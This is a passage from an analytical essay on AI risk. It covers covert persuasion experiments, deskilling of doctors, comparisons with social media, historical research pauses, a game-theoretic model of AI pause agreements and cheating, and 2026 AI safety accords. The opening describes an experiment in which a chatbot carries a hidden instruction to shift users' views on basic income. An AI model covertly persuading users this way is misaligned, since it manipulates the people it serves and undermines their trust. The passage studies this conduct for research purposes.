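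Opportunities to bring up basic income were scarce, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers therefore added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still had not seen a mention by the end. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the result, though. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

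A smaller experiment on the same platform suggests why persuasion might not build up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media, and for some of them the chatbot put it in a more positive light. This moved their views by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later only 0.101 remained, or about 60%. If an equal dose arrived every three weeks and always faded at that rate, the total would be

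1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5

so the influence would level off at two and a half times the effect of one dose. Two uncertain measurements cannot establish a law of forgetting, but the calculation shows how repeated influence can continue for years without growing. The 21-point shift might have faded too, since the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation.

Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The result does not rule out stronger effects from other methods, because Velez and colleagues kept the hidden instruction restrained and did not train the model to persuade. They also studied only one policy. A chatbot that people had trusted since childhood might gradually influence what they consider normal across many subjects, but nobody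 has tested this, and an experiment would take decades.

### Losing skills to AI

If people lose the skills to work without AI, they may find it hard to take a task back. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction, and the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

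That is a relative fall of about a fifth, which is large for so short a time. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients might explain part of the fall. They also did not test whether practice would restore the skill.

Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite positioning instead. The loss would matter much more if satellite positioning failed and nobody remembered the old method, so how serious it is depends partly on whether society keeps a few people in practice.

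Labour's share of national income would be a useful measure of how much the economy still needs human work. But it fell considerably in the United States in the 2000s, before companies had generative AI, and economists still disagree about why. A further fall alone would not establish gradual disempowerment, because it could also have causes unrelated to AI.

### The comparison with social media

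Social media is the closest recent example of a technology that might do harm mainly through repetition. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety tests focus on single outputs and can miss harm that builds up over many outputs. Every post in a feed might be acceptable while the feed shows someone only one side of an argument. Likewise, an AI assistant might give a lonely user a kind and reasonable answer each evening and gradually make it easier for them to avoid other people.

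Li and colleagues expect the feedback to be tighter with AI than with a social media feed, because AI can write a new reply to the user's latest objection while a feed mostly selects from existing posts. An assistant with a memory can also use what it learned about someone's marriage in a conversation about money. They present this as a set of mechanisms to investigate, not as proof of harm.

The early evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three weeks with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and their satisfaction with real-world social interactions. In a four-week trial of chatbots, the type of conversation researchers assigned made no significant difference to how people fared. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

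Experiments have found some modest effects of social media. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before an election. The participants became slightly happier, knew less about the news and held somewhat less polarised views on policy. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months in 2020, political polarisation did not measurably change.

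None of this shows whether social media has weakened a whole society's ability to correct its mistakes. Someone who leaves Facebook for a month still lives among voters, journalists and politicians who use it, so the experiment can't detect the effects of their collective use. The study of colleges comes closer to measuring such effects because whole student bodies gained access at once, but it examined students' wellbeing rather than how well institutions work. Societies can also still respond, since governments can regulate the companies and people can close their accounts.

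### From individual harm to permanent loss

Harms like these can become an existential catastrophe only if they spread from individual users to institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could happen before AI replaces workers, when teams of people and AI compete with people working alone. If the teams are cheaper but their work reflects human values less faithfully, employers may choose them anyway, and more of the economy and culture will drift from what people want. This theory is plausible, but the paper's data on conversations do not test it.

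There is even less evidence that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people who hand authority to machines may keep the right to overrule them, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. No society has yet handed most of its important decisions to machines, so there is no direct historical evidence on whether all three would fail.

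Researchers can't wait for a permanent loss and then measure it, but they can test whether people are still able to work without AI. A hospital could have its doctors do so for a week each year, much as it tests its backup generator, and compare their results with earlier ones. A tax office could do the same with its staff. If performance recovered after a few days of practice, the dependence would be manageable. If performance got worse every year and retraining took longer each time, that would be evidence that the loss could become irreversible, which is now the least supported part of the argument.

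## Can the pace be controlled, and would extra time be used well?

If a loss might be permanent, it makes sense to slow down before reaching it. But a slowdown helps only if enough people keep to it and somebody does useful work in the meantime, as happened when biologists slowed down in the 1970s.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

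The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should wait longer. The evening before the final session, lawyers warned them that an injured laboratory worker could sue, which seems to have helped them agree.

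The meeting led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to issue rules in June 1976 that required secure laboratories for riskier work and, in some cases, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss had to create such a strain, and the NIH certified it only in late 1976. The rules applied only to researchers at institutions that took NIH money, but at the time that included most American researchers in the field.

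This restraint was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public funders, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The scientists who had stopped also wanted to start again, so they had a strong motive to finish the rules. Compliance became less reliable once there was money to be made. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone an insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. The feared epidemics never came, the NIH relaxed its rules from 1979, and American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria in 1982.

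The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but we can learn very little from it about rival states.

### Bans that have lasted

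The restraint on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol is legally binding on the states that ratified it, but the 2005 United Nations declaration is not binding, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby.

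It is unclear how much of this is due to the bans. Cloning is inefficient and dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to surrogate mothers and got two surviving animals. Few parents want a cloned child, and a country that refuses to clone people loses no military or commercial advantage, which makes a ban much easier to keep.

Gene editing was more tempting. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. A court sent him to prison for three years, which may well have deterred others, but the punishment came after the twins were born.

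Governments can also pause research by withholding money. In October 2014 the United States stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. Funding resumed in December 2017, after the government had used the pause to develop a new system for reviewing proposals. Scientists with other funders were free to continue during the pause.

### The 2023 letter

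On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose the pause. They cited human cloning and other cases of restraint as precedents. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

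No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk had founded a new AI company that same month. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI still did not promise a six-month pause, though one might have changed its plans very little.

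Those who signed the letter got a public debate much sooner than they got the audits. The letter probably helped draw political attention. By November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Other events that year also raised concern, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

### How long can a leader afford to stop?

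Companies and governments usually refuse to pause because they expect a rival to overtake them. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist at Texas A&M University models how long the rival would need. The follower in the model is six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, for instance through published methods.

Suppose the follower is 60 points behind on some scale of ability and gains 10 points a month, 2 from research and 8 from copying. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But if the leader stops, there is less and less to copy. By the time the gap is 30 points, copying brings only 4 points a month. With a constant research speed, the time to catch up is

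ln(1 + c/a) / δ

where a is the monthly gain from research, c is the gain from copying when the leader stops, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Here that is ln(5)/0.133, or about twelve months, twice the apparent lead.

The twelve-month figure is an assumption. Gan takes both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then works backwards to infer that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, the leader could stop for only six months.

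#### When slowing down at home makes the world less safe

The model covers the period from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the leader's programme has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The follower's programme raises the total to 80%. A pause removes the transition risk from new systems while it lasts. The state risk from existing systems continues, but falls as safety research progresses.

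| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | If both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of its computing and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
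| Leader's researchers must use older AI models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

The risk ceiling lowers the danger posed by the leader's programme alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the global danger from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader late in the period, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up, so the world has two very dangerous programmes for longer. An early pause works much better because it comes while the systems are weaker. The model therefore does not support the claim that slowing down unilaterally always backfires.

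Its largest uncertainty is in the difference between the two columns. The first column assumes that whichever country finishes first can make the other's programme harmless, perhaps by intervening against it. If that country can't, even a year's pause by the leader achieves very little.

### Why an agreement to pause gets weaker

A joint pause stops the follower from catching up openly, but each country might still cheat. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and needs less time. A follower that cheats from the start of the agreement needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two. The time available to detect cheating therefore roughly halves over two years, even though the gap in ability stays the same.

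The example gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race, and 3.2 for cheating successfully. A cheat whose rival finds out in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance p of discovery in time satisfies

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

which gives p of about 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors must look harder to keep the chance that high. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on inspection. At the assumed price, inspection is worth buying only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which it is until month 18.9.

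| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering a cheat | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

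Even the best of these falls well short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*. But the time available depends on growth in computing power, which Gan takes as given. A treaty that also froze the number of chips, as Tom Davidson has suggested, would lengthen it considerably.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the particular values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2, and the results depend heavily on them. If governments believed the model's own risk figures, an early race would look so deadly that a leader would stay paused even after catching its rival cheating. The rival would know this, so inspection could not deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation becomes possible in month 6.1 but stops being worthwhile in month 10.4.

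Gan also assumes that a government loses something decisive the moment its rival passes it. In the simulation, however, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first after restarting. A brief lead would matter if the follower could use it, for example to disable the leader's systems. Otherwise, the follower would have much less reason to cheat, and the agreement might last longer.

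A 32% chance of discovery also means that a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A government that judges risks by their average outcome might accept those odds of a rival cheating unnoticed, but many defence ministries would not.

### The cryptography request

In December 2026 a dispute over code-breaking raised some of these problems in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies had told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might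 steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public, and said that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

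Three days later the NSA disputed the reports of a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows the release of new models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the American government has more control over the pace of AI than its public policy suggests, but outsiders cannot judge how well it uses that control.

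A pause would have protected people if rivals would otherwise have stolen the knowledge, but if rivals would have found the weaknesses independently, it would mainly have delayed the warning to banks and hospitals. The companies' secrecy is a compromise that limits copying without ending the research. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. But both companies have a commercial interest in continuing, so their argument against slowing down deserves the same scrutiny as any other industry's.

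Anthropic and OpenAI used the warning time for defence, bringing forward the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations have to make the same change, and many have smaller budgets and older equipment.

### What governments and companies have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) dates from 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact for companies to police themselves, reached after the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called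 it only a start.

The original text had no deadlines. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The six companies have until the end of the year to hire outside auditors, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

In November a smaller group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The United States and China did not sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) classes the text as a diplomatic statement, in which the signatories accept that no state or company can manage all the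 risks alone.

Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He can't compel them to do it.

| Measure | Content | Date | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal safety team, outside auditor, plan for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | No |
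| White House Accord | Minimum internal standards; companies "aim" to hold a board review | 31 January 2027 | No |
| Paris Call | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | None | No |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal | Global framework with independent oversight | November 2027 | No; only a proposal so far |
| EU AI Act | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Yes |

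Voluntary promises can still have some legal effect. American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a company that advertised an independent audit but never had one might face legal action. But nothing in the Accord requires a company to delay a model that fails its audit, and none of these measures sets a limit on the pace of development.

### Pressure and calendar time

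Opponents of pausing often argue that institutions act only under pressure, so a pause would be wasted. Recent events partly support this. The Accord followed a series of failures, and the two AI companies hurried to replace their encryption after they learned how weak it was. European officials had two years' notice of the AI Act's high-risk rules, but the technical standards were still late. On this view, a six-month pause in 2023 would have ended with most of the protocols unwritten.

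The reply is that pressure gets people to start, but some of the work takes time even under pressure. Curtiss's weakened bacteria took well over a year of laboratory work, though an entire field was waiting for them. Legislators have to hear from the people a law will affect, and courts need real disputes before they can settle what it means. Some safety questions concern effects that take years to appear, and extra staff won't make them appear sooner.

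AI may speed up the reading, coding and running of experiments in safety research. How far extra computing power can replace time is uncertain. In Gan's model, quadrupling the share of computing power that goes to safety makes learning only one and a half times as fast, while a year of ordinary safety research cuts the later danger by almost two thirds. These figures support the case for waiting, but Gan assumed the first and derived the second from the AI Futures Project's guess about how much good regulation would help.

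A pause could itself create pressure to use the time well if developers could restart only after meeting agreed conditions, as the biologists did. Suppose regulators need eighteen months to develop a reliable test for dangerous systems, and governments agree to a two-year pause. If nobody starts until month nine, the test arrives three months after development resumes, and the pause may have done more harm than good, which Bostrom warns can happen when a pause is badly designed. If work starts at once, the test is ready in month 18, which in Gan's example is less than a month before the agreement stops being worth keeping.
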